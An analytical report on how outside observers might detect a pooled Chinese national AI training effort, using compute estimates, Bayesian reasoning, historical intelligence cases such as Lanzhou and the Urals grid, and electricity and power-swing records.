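# Observable signatures of a pooled Chinese national AI training effort

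## What pooling would mean, and where China's AI compute stands now

In a pooled national AI training effort, the Chinese government would take computing capacity from many organizations and use it to train a single frontier model, meaning a model at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Rival technology companies, state telecom carriers and local governments currently hold China's AI chips, and each runs its machines for its own purposes. No public evidence shows that Beijing has begun to pool them. The possibility is still worth examining, partly because the chips could train a larger model together than apart, and partly because American policy and any future agreement to limit AI depend on whether outsiders would notice such an effort.

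### Why one training run takes so many chips

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds a neural network large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Both happen on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. "Compute" is the usual word for the capacity these chips provide. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

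Inference requests are independent of one another, so a company can spread them across any number of buildings. In training, however, each accelerator processes its own share of the data, and the accelerators must then combine their results before the next step can begin, so one slow link can hold up the rest. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, needed about 25,000 graphics processors, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study of export controls by the think tank CSIS. The research group Epoch AI says in a report on Huawei's chips that frontier models require tens of thousands of accelerators. It notes that at this scale the chips spend more of their time idle, waiting for data, which lowers the cluster's utilization, the share of its peak speed that it achieves.

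Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. On this scale, Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 and Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it can be misleading. For example, Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has a low H100e rating but is arguably better than the H100 at inference. Data centers are measured by IT power, the electricity a site can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Analysts can estimate how many H100e a site holds from its IT power and the type of chip it uses.

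A worked example gives a sense of scale. Take a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a round number, and suppose that it must finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to the table of chip specifications that Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, compiled. So:

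- One H100e delivers 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days.
- The run needs 10^27 ÷ (3.4 × 10^21) ≈ 290,000 H100e.

A single H100 would take about 80,000 years to complete the run. The estimate of 290,000 H100e, equal to roughly 385,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, rises to about 470,000 H100e at 25% utilization. It would fall by about half if a developer managed to do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic.

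No known Chinese site is that large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the country's biggest, has about 81,000 H100e in operation (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Alone, it would need about a year for the same run. A Chinese developer that wanted to finish sooner would have to build a much bigger site or combine several, although combining only its own sites would not be pooling.

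### What counts as pooling

Pooling means placing compute that belongs to several organizations under one command for one frontier training effort. Command means the power to decide what the machines run and to turn other users away. It does not require a change in legal ownership. An effort includes more than a single training run, because developers also use compute for experiments and for generating training data. Clusters in different provinces could therefore belong to one pooled effort without working on the same computation.

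Several ordinary features of Chinese AI can be mistaken for pooling. The most obvious is the amount of state-backed construction. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), written by an American intelligence firm and a Washington think tank, describes a state-directed campaign with more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. But the state can pay for a data center, or order a company to put Chinese chips in it, without deciding whose model it trains. A subsidized center that sells time to ten start-ups adds to national compute without pooling it. The $295 billion data center plan would not pool compute either, unless it also assigned the machines to one effort. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the existing arrangement with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state arranges energy,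 land, chips and talent, and the firms then compete. Under pooling, the government would also take charge of training the models.

The national "computing power network" can also be mistaken for pooling. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, describes it as a project to connect computing facilities across the country into a single network, and it is part of the Five-Year Plan for 2026–30. In practice, such a network sends many customers' separate jobs to wherever machines are free, while a pooled effort would give one customer a great many machines and make the others wait. The jobs already running on this infrastructure are modest. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, mentions a system that monitors the hygiene of rice-noodle vendors in Changsha and a city government in Gansu that uses a DeepSeek model for public services. The network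 is still relevant because its fiber and scheduling software could make it easier for Beijing to assemble machines for a single large user.

Competing developers can also build near each other without pooling their compute, even if their sites look like one project in a photograph. DeepSeek and Z.AI, which are rivals, are each building data centers of a gigawatt or more in the same part of northern China, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. Cheap power, cool weather and empty land are enough to explain why both are there.

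### Three forms it could take

Beijing could build one new campus and fill it with accelerators from several organizations' stocks, or from orders that would otherwise have gone to them. This is the simplest option technically, because the chips can all be of one kind and the links between them short. But a campus of 290,000 H100e would be more than three times the size of Horinger and would take a third of Huawei's 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100e. The main traces would be a huge construction site, a cooling plant to match, and a grid connection larger than any that China's present AI sites require.

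Requisition would be quicker, because the government would order companies to hand over clusters that are already running instead of building new ones. It would get Nvidia chips from several generations, some legal and some smuggled, alongside accelerators from Huawei and about ten smaller Chinese makers. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips use different software, so engineers would have to port training code between them. The main training run could be no larger than the biggest cluster could support unless the government moved the chips or connected the sites. The signs of requisition would be mostly commercial. Cloud customers would find capacity scarce or expensive, and the companies' own models would arrive late.

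The remaining possibility is one training run spread over linked sites. The chips stay where they are, and long-distance fiber carries intermediate results between sites. This avoids the size limit on any single site, but if chips wait longer for data, utilization falls. The worked example shows how much a fall from 40% to 25% raises the number of chips needed. Such a run would produce heavy, regular traffic between the sites for weeks, and purchases of fiber and network equipment would come first.

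These forms can overlap. A government that requisitioned five clusters might link the best two for the main run and use the other three for experiments. It might also start by requisitioning clusters while it built a new campus.

### Who holds the compute now

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The figure for late 2026 is probably in the upper part of that range, since the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million in October, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 290,000 H100e of the worked example is about a tenth of ChinaTalk's central figure and a smaller share of the Institute's. China has enough chips for such a run, but they are spread across too many organizations.

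ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e also includes about 1 million that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Beijing could pressure those companies, but it cannot requisition a data center in Malaysia. The supply of rented chips is also in doubt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes moves by Washington in November 2026 against both smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. For most purposes, Beijing could pool only the compute inside China, which is around 1.8 million H100e on ChinaTalk's central figures.

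A breakdown of that stock by company is hard to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) groups all Chinese buyers together and excludes smuggled chips, which may be numerous. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, and their holders have good reason not to disclose them.

The nearest substitute is *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracked over 1,000 data centers with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, belonging to more than 60 operators. It covers data centers of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to who has the accelerators. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the largest single user. It occupies about a fifth of the national total and rents nearly all of that space. The state telecom carriers own about a third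 of the total, down from a majority in the 2010s. The two shares may overlap, since ByteDance could be renting from the carriers. Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Alibaba also designs its own accelerators.

Huawei makes the most important domestic chips, sells them to the other companies on this list and runs large data centers itself. A government that wanted to pool compute quietly might well start by redirecting Huawei's chip deliveries before they reached customers. DeepSeek is far smaller than the internet giants and has trained its models on Nvidia chips, but its gigawatt project in the north would considerably strengthen its position. Local governments matter more as hosts and sponsors than as developers. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble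 for data centers in which towns and counties are winning investment away from some major cities.

Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that the 400,000 Ascend chips Huawei aimed to produce that year could, on paper, perform 10^28 FLOP annually, ten times the run in the worked example. They nonetheless judged the chips insufficient for a leading model because dozens of developers shared them, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Huawei clusters had a record of poor utilization. Pooling would fully solve the problem of chips being split among developers. It could free up inference capacity only by taking machines away from paying users, and it would not improve utilization, which might get worse if the run had to span several sites. The case for pooling is thus weaker than the raw totals suggest, though it gets stronger as foreign supply shrinks and each domestic chip becomes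 harder to replace.

In February 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a policy of moving data centers from crowded eastern cities to inland regions with spare renewable power and cooler air. It designates eight national hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, and ten clusters of data centers within them. According to Hanso, provincial officials lead construction in several hubs, and the National Data Administration, inaugurated in 2023, does much of the coordinating between them. Storage and model training move inland, while work that cannot tolerate delay, such as computing for self-driving cars, stays in the east near its users.

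The shift is well advanced. More than half of the data center capacity in China's project pipeline is in the north and northwest, according to BloombergNEF research cited in The Star, and large projects now need national approval before construction. Beijing introduced that requirement to limit speculative and duplicate building. Together, the shift and the approval requirement would produce a giant, centrally approved training campus in Inner Mongolia even if nobody in Beijing had ever considered pooling.

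## When an observation is evidence of pooling

Photographs of a giant training campus in Inner Mongolia would be strong evidence that somebody was building at great scale but very weak evidence of pooling, because the claim that "China is running a pooled effort" combines answers to several questions, and scale is only one of them.

### Four questions

1. Does a facility exist?
2. How large is it?
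3. What does its operator use it for?
4. Who commands it?

Each of these questions assumes an answer to the one before it. Outsiders are far better at answering the first two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find large data centers through news reports, company statements and satellite images. They recognize the buildings by their cooling units, backup generators and substations, and estimate their power and number of chips, often from the cooling equipment. But Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave its user unknown, because AI companies often keep their rental deals secret. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, where many local governments post building and air-quality permits online.

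Whether compute is pooled depends on the answers to the third and fourth questions, which concern use and command. If Beijing requisitioned clusters that were already running, the answers to the first two questions would not change. A new campus would produce much more observable evidence, but observers could not tell from its size alone whose orders its operators followed.

Some physical evidence can help answer the third question. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a method for recognizing training from the pattern of a data center's electricity use. Even a perfect result wouldn't answer the fourth question, because ByteDance training its own model and a state project training on ByteDance's machines could draw power in exactly the same way.

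### How far one observation should move an analyst

An observation matters here if it is "diagnostic", the term Richards Heuer uses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) for evidence that helps to decide between competing explanations. In Heuer's example, a fever is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he has analysts list the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then look for the items that separate one hypothesis from another.

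A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of an observation if pooling is under way, divided by its probability if pooling is not under way. To update a belief, the analyst converts it to odds and multiplies:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst starts 5% confident that China is pooling its compute, which is odds of 1 to 19. This figure and the ones that follow are illustrative.

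- **A weak indicator.** Beijing restricts foreign travel by AI researchers. The probability of this might be 0.9 under pooling and 0.6 without it, since a government has other reasons to keep valuable researchers at home. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 19, and confidence rises to about 7%.
- **A strong indicator.** Several cloud companies withdraw rented accelerators from their customers at the same time. The probability might be 0.5 under pooling and 0.02 without it. The ratio is 25, the odds become 25 to 19, and confidence rises to about 57%.

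The withdrawals are much better evidence of pooling than the travel restrictions. Pooling would be more likely to produce the restrictions, but the restrictions are also much more likely to occur without it. An analyst who considers only how likely pooling is to produce each observation will therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

The strong result is also the more fragile one, because it rests on the 0.02, which can change from year to year. If chips become scarce for some other reason, cloud companies may take machines back from customers without any order from Beijing. Recent US moves against smuggled and foreign-rented chips could cause such a shortage. If the 0.02 rises to 0.2, the ratio falls from 25 to 2.5, and the analyst is only about 12% confident of pooling.

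The starting probability also matters. With a likelihood ratio of 25, someone who starts at 1% ends at 20%, and someone who starts at 20% ends at 86%. They could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether China is pooling its chips. There is no long record of countries pooling AI chips that would settle which starting probability is right.

### Indicators that come together, and traces nobody could see

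When an analyst combines several weak indicators, each new observation needs a likelihood ratio that takes the earlier ones as given. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 58, enough to raise a probability of 5% to 75%. But indicators of a data center project are rarely independent. Cleared land, a new substation, transformer orders, a cooling plant and dormitories for construction workers all follow from a decision to build. Once an analyst knows about the land and the substation, the dormitories are likely under either hypothesis, so their ratio is close to 1.

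Reports can overlap in the same way. If two news stories about withdrawn accelerators were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 625 and raise the analyst's estimate from 5% to 97%. If both reporters had spoken to the same chip trader, the second story would add almost nothing and the estimate should stay near 57%. Heuer warns that analysts put too much trust in consistent information, which may be consistent only because it is redundant. Evidence from independent methods is worth much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, argues that combining such methods raises the chance of finding a hidden facility.

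The same arithmetic applies when a search finds no traces of pooling, and the estimate should fall further if the search was likely to find them. If the search had a 90% chance of finding traces if pooling were happening, the analyst's 5% estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 4.5%. Both figures assume that the search raises no false alarms.

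The lack of public evidence for pooling today is stronger evidence against some forms of pooling than others. It is some evidence against a new campus of 290,000 H100e, which would be hard to miss. It is weaker evidence against requisition, which might leave traces only in contracts and customers' complaints. The absence of a particular Chinese site from a public catalog also doesn't mean much. Epoch AI estimates that its own catalog covers 46% of the world's AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

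### Searching a country and checking a site

Koopmanschap and Barten separate monitoring known chips from finding hidden ones, and expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first as facilities get smaller. One reason is the number of candidate sites. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100e, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Other kinds of site add to the candidates, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could equally belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), some detection methods may not distinguish an underground data center from other underground construction.

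Suppose a test catches 90% of the facilities an analyst is looking for and wrongly flags 1% of other sites. If the analyst already thinks a site is 50% likely to be a target, a positive result raises that to about 99%. If the analyst instead runs the test on 1,000 data centers, only one of which is a target, it will flag about ten of the others and probably the target too, so each flagged site has about a one-in-twelve chance of being the target.

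The study of power traces tests electricity use in 300-second windows and allows a false-alarm rate of 1% per window. A day has 288 such windows, so a data center that did no training would still set off about three alarms daily. One remedy is to count the alarms over a fixed period and flag a site only when there are too many to be chance. In 2,000 day-long trials without training, this rule wrongly flagged two. At that rate, a search of a thousand sites would wrongly flag about one, but it would require detailed power readings from all of them, which an outsider looking at China would struggle to get.

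A sensible search therefore has stages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends pairing satellite images and open sources with inspections of suspect sites. Outsiders looking for pooling can't inspect anything, but they have fewer sites to check than inspectors hunting for small hidden clusters, because a run on the scale of 290,000 H100e needs very large sites and there aren't many of those. Unless Beijing hid them, most of the work would be confirming how the sites are used and who commands them.

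### The plant at Lanzhou

China's first atomic bomb is a useful test case because historians can now compare the American estimates with Chinese accounts. A bomb needs either plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or uranium that is around 90% U-235, a rare isotope. China used uranium. Its plant at Lanzhou enriched it by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of stages that each raise the share of U-235 slightly.

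In *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (April 1962), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, American analysts suspected that the building was a diffusion plant and judged that it could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1965. By July 1963 they had new aerial photographs and no longer doubted that it was one. But the photographs showed only two of a probable 38 transformers in place, and the main building looked too small. It had room for about 1,800 compressor stages, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the analysts thought that weapon-grade uranium required about 4,000. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) changed the earliest date to 1966 and called 1968–69 more likely.

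The plant was already running. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) reconstructs the timeline from Chinese sources. Workers finished installing the cascades in November 1962 and started the first group in April 1963, two months before the latest of those photographs. The plant began producing 90% enriched uranium on January 14, 1964. Better photographs had made the estimate worse because the analysts, who saw the building and the transformers clearly enough, were wrong about how much of each the plant needed.

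The analysts made a different mistake at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, where photographs showed an installation with elaborate security. They took it for a small plutonium reactor, and *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) traces their expectation of a plutonium bomb to this discovery. Atomic-Energy.ru describes the site as a fuel plant that does not handle separated plutonium. According to Zhang, China's first production reactor was at Jiuquan and started only in October 1966, because planners had suspended work on it to give Lanzhou priority.

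In August 1964 the agencies produced one more estimate, the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), which contains good examples of both confirmation and search. The confirmation came from new photographs of a suspect site at Lop Nur, in China's far west, which showed a 325-foot tower and work on bunkers. The analysts correctly concluded that this was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. They also searched for a second reactor that might have supplied plutonium. They had photographed about half of the places where geography would allow one, along with much of the area around nearly every site with signs of atomic work, and had found nothing. Finding nothing in half of the possible places should roughly halve the odds that such a reactor exists, and the analysts correctly judged it unlikely.

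They still got the forecast wrong. The August estimate put the test sometime after the end of 1964, but China carried it out on October 16. They noticed that it was odd to finish a test site with no bomb to test, but attributed this to uneven progress in Chinese programs. They considered whether the material could come from an undiscovered reactor or foreign supplies. The estimate's declassified text describes the Lanzhou plant as "incomplete" and does not mention the possibility that it was already producing weapon-grade uranium, although the plant had been in full operation for about a month when the estimate was written. Heuer's first step is to list the possible hypotheses, since an analyst who leaves out the correct one cannot arrive at it.

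Air Force technical data then showed that the device had used uranium. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that this came "to our surprise" (Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). The Defense Intelligence Agency named Lanzhou as the source in November. In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), the agencies still thought Lanzhou had probably done only part of the enrichment and a separate electromagnetic process the rest. They made a similar error in a 1972 estimate, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, which described China's second diffusion plant as still under construction. According to Zhang's chronology, it had been operating since June 1970.

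The analysts answered the first of the four questions correctly. They got the second wrong because they measured the building but misjudged its capacity, and so also misjudged what Lanzhou was producing in 1964, the third question. At Baotou they got the third wrong directly. They didn't need to ask the fourth, because nobody doubted that the Chinese government commanded its own bomb program. That question would be harder to answer about pooling.

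An analyst of AI could make a similar mistake about capacity. The highest estimate for the 10^27 FLOP run is 470,000 H100e, more than three times what an efficient developer working in 8-bit arithmetic would need. An analyst who used that estimate could correctly count every chip on a campus of 150,000 H100e and still dismiss the campus as too small.

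## Electricity and grid records

Analysts can estimate a site's computing capacity from its electricity supply without counting its chips, because every accelerator needs power that someone has to generate and deliver.

### From chips to megawatts

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but each chip shares a server with processors, memory and fans. An eight-chip server can draw 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. So 100,000 H100s need roughly 130 MW, and cooling can bring the total to about 150 MW.

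Huawei's chips need more power for the same rated speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Inner Mongolia campus at 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power. At that ratio:

- 170 MW ÷ 81,000 H100e ≈ 2.1 kW per H100e.
- One million H100e would need about 2.1 GW.
- The 290,000 H100e for the 10^27 FLOP run would need about 0.61 GW.

Cooling might add 10 to 20% to these figures, but servers seldom draw all the power a site can supply. These corrections partly cancel, so 2.1 GW is a fair guess at the average draw of a million H100e.

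The ratio of power to computing capacity depends heavily on the chip. Epoch AI expects a future Horinger building to add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. One gigawatt of IT power could therefore support about 770,000 H100e with H100s, 480,000 at Horinger's present ratio, or 275,000 with the newer Ascends. An analyst who measured a site's power perfectly could still repeat the Lanzhou mistake by assuming the wrong chip, and misjudge the site's capacity by a factor of nearly three.

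### Where 2.1 gigawatts would stand out

Drawing 2.1 GW continuously, the campus would use about 18 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, or 1.6 TWh in a 31-day month. China used 870.9 TWh in October 2026, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), so the campus would account for about 0.2% of the total. Weather alone changes the total by more than that. Household use was about 7.4 TWh (6.4%) lower than a year earlier, mostly because the previous October had been unusually hot, and that drop is nearly five times what the campus would use in a month.

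In the same release, "internet data services" used 9.9 TWh in October, 34.7% more than a year earlier. A campus of a million H100e would add 16% to this monthly total. An analyst would probably notice if the whole campus started up at once, since the July figure in China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026) was also 9.9 TWh. But large campuses open one building at a time, as Horinger has, and the category's monthly use grew by about 2.6 TWh over the year without any pooling.

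The "internet data services" line also misses much of the country's computing. Chinese computing centers used 170 TWh in 2025, according to China Youth Daily's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026). The National Energy Administration's growth rates imply that the line was only about 63 TWh in the first ten months of that year, so it probably covered less than half of the computing centers' use. The rest presumably appears under other industries, so a new campus might be missing from the line just because statisticians classify its owner elsewhere.

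Officials expect computing's electricity use to grow by at least 100 TWh each year until 2030, when it would reach 800 TWh. A million H100e would account for about ten weeks of that growth.

Inner Mongolia is a smaller area to search, but it exports a very large amount of electricity. Eight ultra-high-voltage lines can carry 48.7 GW out of the region (Gao, 2026, *内蒙古特高压累计外送电量突破1万亿千瓦时 可满足约8.85亿人一年生活用电*). They carried 114.6 TWh in 2026 up to July 12, an average of almost 25 GW (Gao, 2026, *内蒙古今年特高压外送电量破千亿千瓦时 清洁电力占比达30.16%*). Manufacturing, mining and construction use 90% of the electricity that businesses consume in the region, according to Science and Technology Daily's *新兴产业增势强劲 内蒙古半年电力消费指数同比增长7.51%* (2026). The same article reports that the region's index of power use by information and software services rose 57% in the first half of 2026, so rapid growth in this sector is normal.

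Science and Technology Daily also reports that the region's official AI computing capacity was 326,000 petaflops in July. That equals about 330,000 H100s if officials count in 16-bit arithmetic. A new campus of a million H100e would be about three times the reported capacity, so it would be far more visible in the compute statistics than in the electricity statistics, if officials included it.

The electricity figures are more useful at the city level. Data services in Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city that hosts sites for Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek, used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, Caixin Global reports. That is an average of 0.92 GW. The campus would more than triple that average.

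| Official figure | Size | 290,000 H100e (0.61 GW), by comparison | 1 million H100e (2.1 GW), by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity use in China, October 2026 | 870.9 TWh | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Internet data services in China, October 2026 | 9.9 TWh | 5% | 16% |
| Inner Mongolia's ultra-high-voltage export capacity | 48.7 GW | 1% | 4% |
| Internet data services in Ulanqab, first half of 2026 | 4 TWh | 66% | 228% |

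Even the smaller of the two campuses would use about 2.6 TWh in half a year, more than Ulanqab's growth of 1.8 TWh (85%) over the previous year. But the city had signed 109 computing projects by October, according to China Youth Daily, and several of them opening together could cause the same increase.

These comparisons all assume new machines, but requisitioned clusters already draw power and would keep drawing it through the same meters. If the government moved the chips to a new campus, consumption would fall in some cities and rise in another, while the national total stayed about the same. That pattern would be weak evidence of pooling, because the "Eastern Data, Western Compute" policy is already moving load from east to west.

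### Which records exist, and who can read them

The National Energy Administration publishes monthly electricity figures about three weeks after the month ends. It breaks them down by industry, but not by company or site. Regional authorities publish less regularly and often give only growth rates or indexes, as Inner Mongolia does. City figures like Ulanqab's appear when a local statistics bureau or a journalist decides they are worth announcing.

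Grid construction records give more specific locations. *Inner Mongolia to build 12 UHV power projects during 2026–30* (2026) lists starting points for new ultra-high-voltage lines, including Ulanqab and Baotou. China's grid companies also buy transformers and other substation equipment through tenders. From a tender for a large new substation, an analyst can infer where somebody expects demand and roughly how much, often a year or more before the demand arrives. The tender may not identify the customer, and a substation near an export hub could serve wind farms instead of a data center.

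Green-power contracts can be more specific. Under "direct green-power connection", a wind or solar project supplies a nearby customer over a dedicated line. By the end of September 2026, 24 provinces had published rules for such projects, and local authorities had approved 12 for computing facilities, according to Xinhua's *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (2026). An analyst could read the documents for all 12 projects in an afternoon. Each project links a power supply of known size to a particular computing facility, and ideally to a named company.

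Building approvals can help estimate when a building will open. Epoch AI used a local government notice about a completion filing, from around September 23, 2026, to make this estimate for one of Horinger's buildings.

The most informative records are not public. Grid dispatchers can see the load on each major line and substation in real time, and the utility has each customer's meter readings and bills. The Chinese government could use these records to check any data center's consumption at any time, but a foreign government would need a spy or a hacker to get them.

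Beijing has not closed its headline electricity statistics to foreigners, but it's less clear how long the finer detail will stay open. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to several collections, including its statistical yearbooks. Those yearbooks are a standard source for local figures by industry, the level of detail at which a training campus would stand out.

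### The Urals grid in a magazine photograph

American analysts once did this kind of work with far worse records. In the 1950s the Soviet Union kept the Urals' electricity supply secret because the region held some of its most important nuclear plants. The CIA wanted to know how much power those plants used, since a plant's output of bomb material was proportional to its consumption. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem, tells the story in *The Decryption of a Picture*.

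In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves showed him a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the Sverdlovsk control room where dispatchers ran the Urals grid. A diagram on the wall showed the power stations, the substations and the lines between them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges. Reeves had once controlled Boston's electricity from a similar room, but he had never seen a Russian one and didn't know what the symbols meant.

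Reeves started with an unusual power station, the Kama hydroelectric plant, which had 24 small generators. He recognized the way its lines joined up from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. The Soviet press had also reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk. He followed those lines across the wall to the substation, then followed another line from there to more stations. A British delegation had counted five generators at one plant and eight at another in 1957, and the symbols on the corresponding boards matched those counts.

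The rest of the work took months. An anniversary book on the region's electricity industry gave the length of a power line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and found that it ended well short of Sverdlovsk, at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant. Photographs from unmanned balloons showed where power lines cut through the forest. He roughly counted his sources as 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

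In April 1959 he estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. Photographs of the plant taken by a U-2 spy plane that July showed that his figure was only about 10% too high.

Reeves's analysis worked so well because he had the expertise and could check each inference against independent sources. The target was also very large for its grid. The CIA's *ELECTRIC POWER IN THE URAL REGION, USSR*, a later photographic study, put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, so the enrichment plant took the equivalent of 15% of it. Inner Mongolia has 180 GW of capacity in renewables alone, according to Science and Technology Daily, and a 2.1 GW load is about 1% of that.

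The CIA's economists were trying another method, estimating the region's total generation and subtracting ordinary consumption. In Inner Mongolia today, a small error in either number would exceed the campus's entire consumption. Reeves's method would be less affected by the larger scale because it followed particular lines to particular places. It would also be much easier now, since analysts can see the lines directly in satellite images.

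Reeves could estimate the size of all three sites from the grid, but not their purpose. He already knew what two of them did. He could say only that the third, near Nizhnyaya Tura, apparently used up to 100 MW. U-2 photographs later showed that nuclear weapons were made and stored there.

### Power that never reaches the public grid

Reeves could also rely on the power arriving over long-distance lines. This method finds less evidence when a data center generates its own electricity. China's first direct green-power project for a data center opened in Ulanqab in July 2025 with 300 MW of wind and solar capacity and 45 MW of storage, according to China Youth Daily. Because wind and sunlight vary, it should supply a little over 0.8 TWh a year, an average of about 91 MW. That is enough to run about 43,000 H100e at Horinger's ratio.

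Under the same assumptions, a million H100e would need about 7 GW of wind and solar, plus a grid connection or vast storage for calm nights. A private coal or gas plant would be more compact and steadier but would need fuel deliveries. Either way, the observable sign would be large equipment on the ground instead of a trace in the grid records.

A campus that generated half of its power on site would still have a substation and a power line, but an analyst who estimated its size from those alone would get half the true figure. Estimates from grid records are therefore minimums when a campus may generate some of its own power.

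### What the load's shape can reveal

Two gigawatts of steady demand could come from aluminum smelters instead of a data center. Smelting takes about 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, so smelters making 1.4 million tonnes a year would use as much electricity as a million H100e. An ordinary data center's load is also steady, because thousands of unrelated jobs start and stop at different times and their fluctuations largely cancel out.

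In a large training run, the chips all draw nearly full power while they calculate and can fall close to idle while they combine their results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports this pattern using data from real training jobs. An H100's power drops by 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply. If 100,000 H100s dropped at the same time, the load from the chips alone would fall by 56 MW and then jump back up.

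In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, the power swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Inference doesn't produce similar patterns, according to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). A strong, regular swing from a known data center is therefore good evidence that a model is being trained there, and the size of the swing indicates how many chips are working in sync.

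Fast swings in a data center's power demand are hard to measure. A meter that averages over 15 minutes would blend 360 cycles of a swing at 0.4 cycles per second into one number. To detect the swing, utilities need synchrophasors, grid sensors that typically report 30 or 60 times a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia's data center industry, found a swing of about 0.4 cycles per second in a year of such data. The swing came from data center workloads, although engineers had first taken it for a stability problem on the grid. A faster oscillation in Dominion's records, at nearly 15 cycles per second, came from a facility's backup power equipment rather than from AI workloads.

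In China the grid companies own the sensors, so Beijing could make this measurement and outsiders generally could not. Outsiders might still detect very large swings, because these spread through a grid. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 MW that grid operators as far away as New England recorded, according to Choukse and colleagues. If the 290,000 H100e run used half of its 610 MW for accelerators, and they behaved like H100s, its swing would be about 240 MW. American researchers already monitor grid frequency with sensors plugged into ordinary wall sockets, and an embassy in Beijing could do the same. But one sensor could not locate the source, and power plants also cause oscillations.

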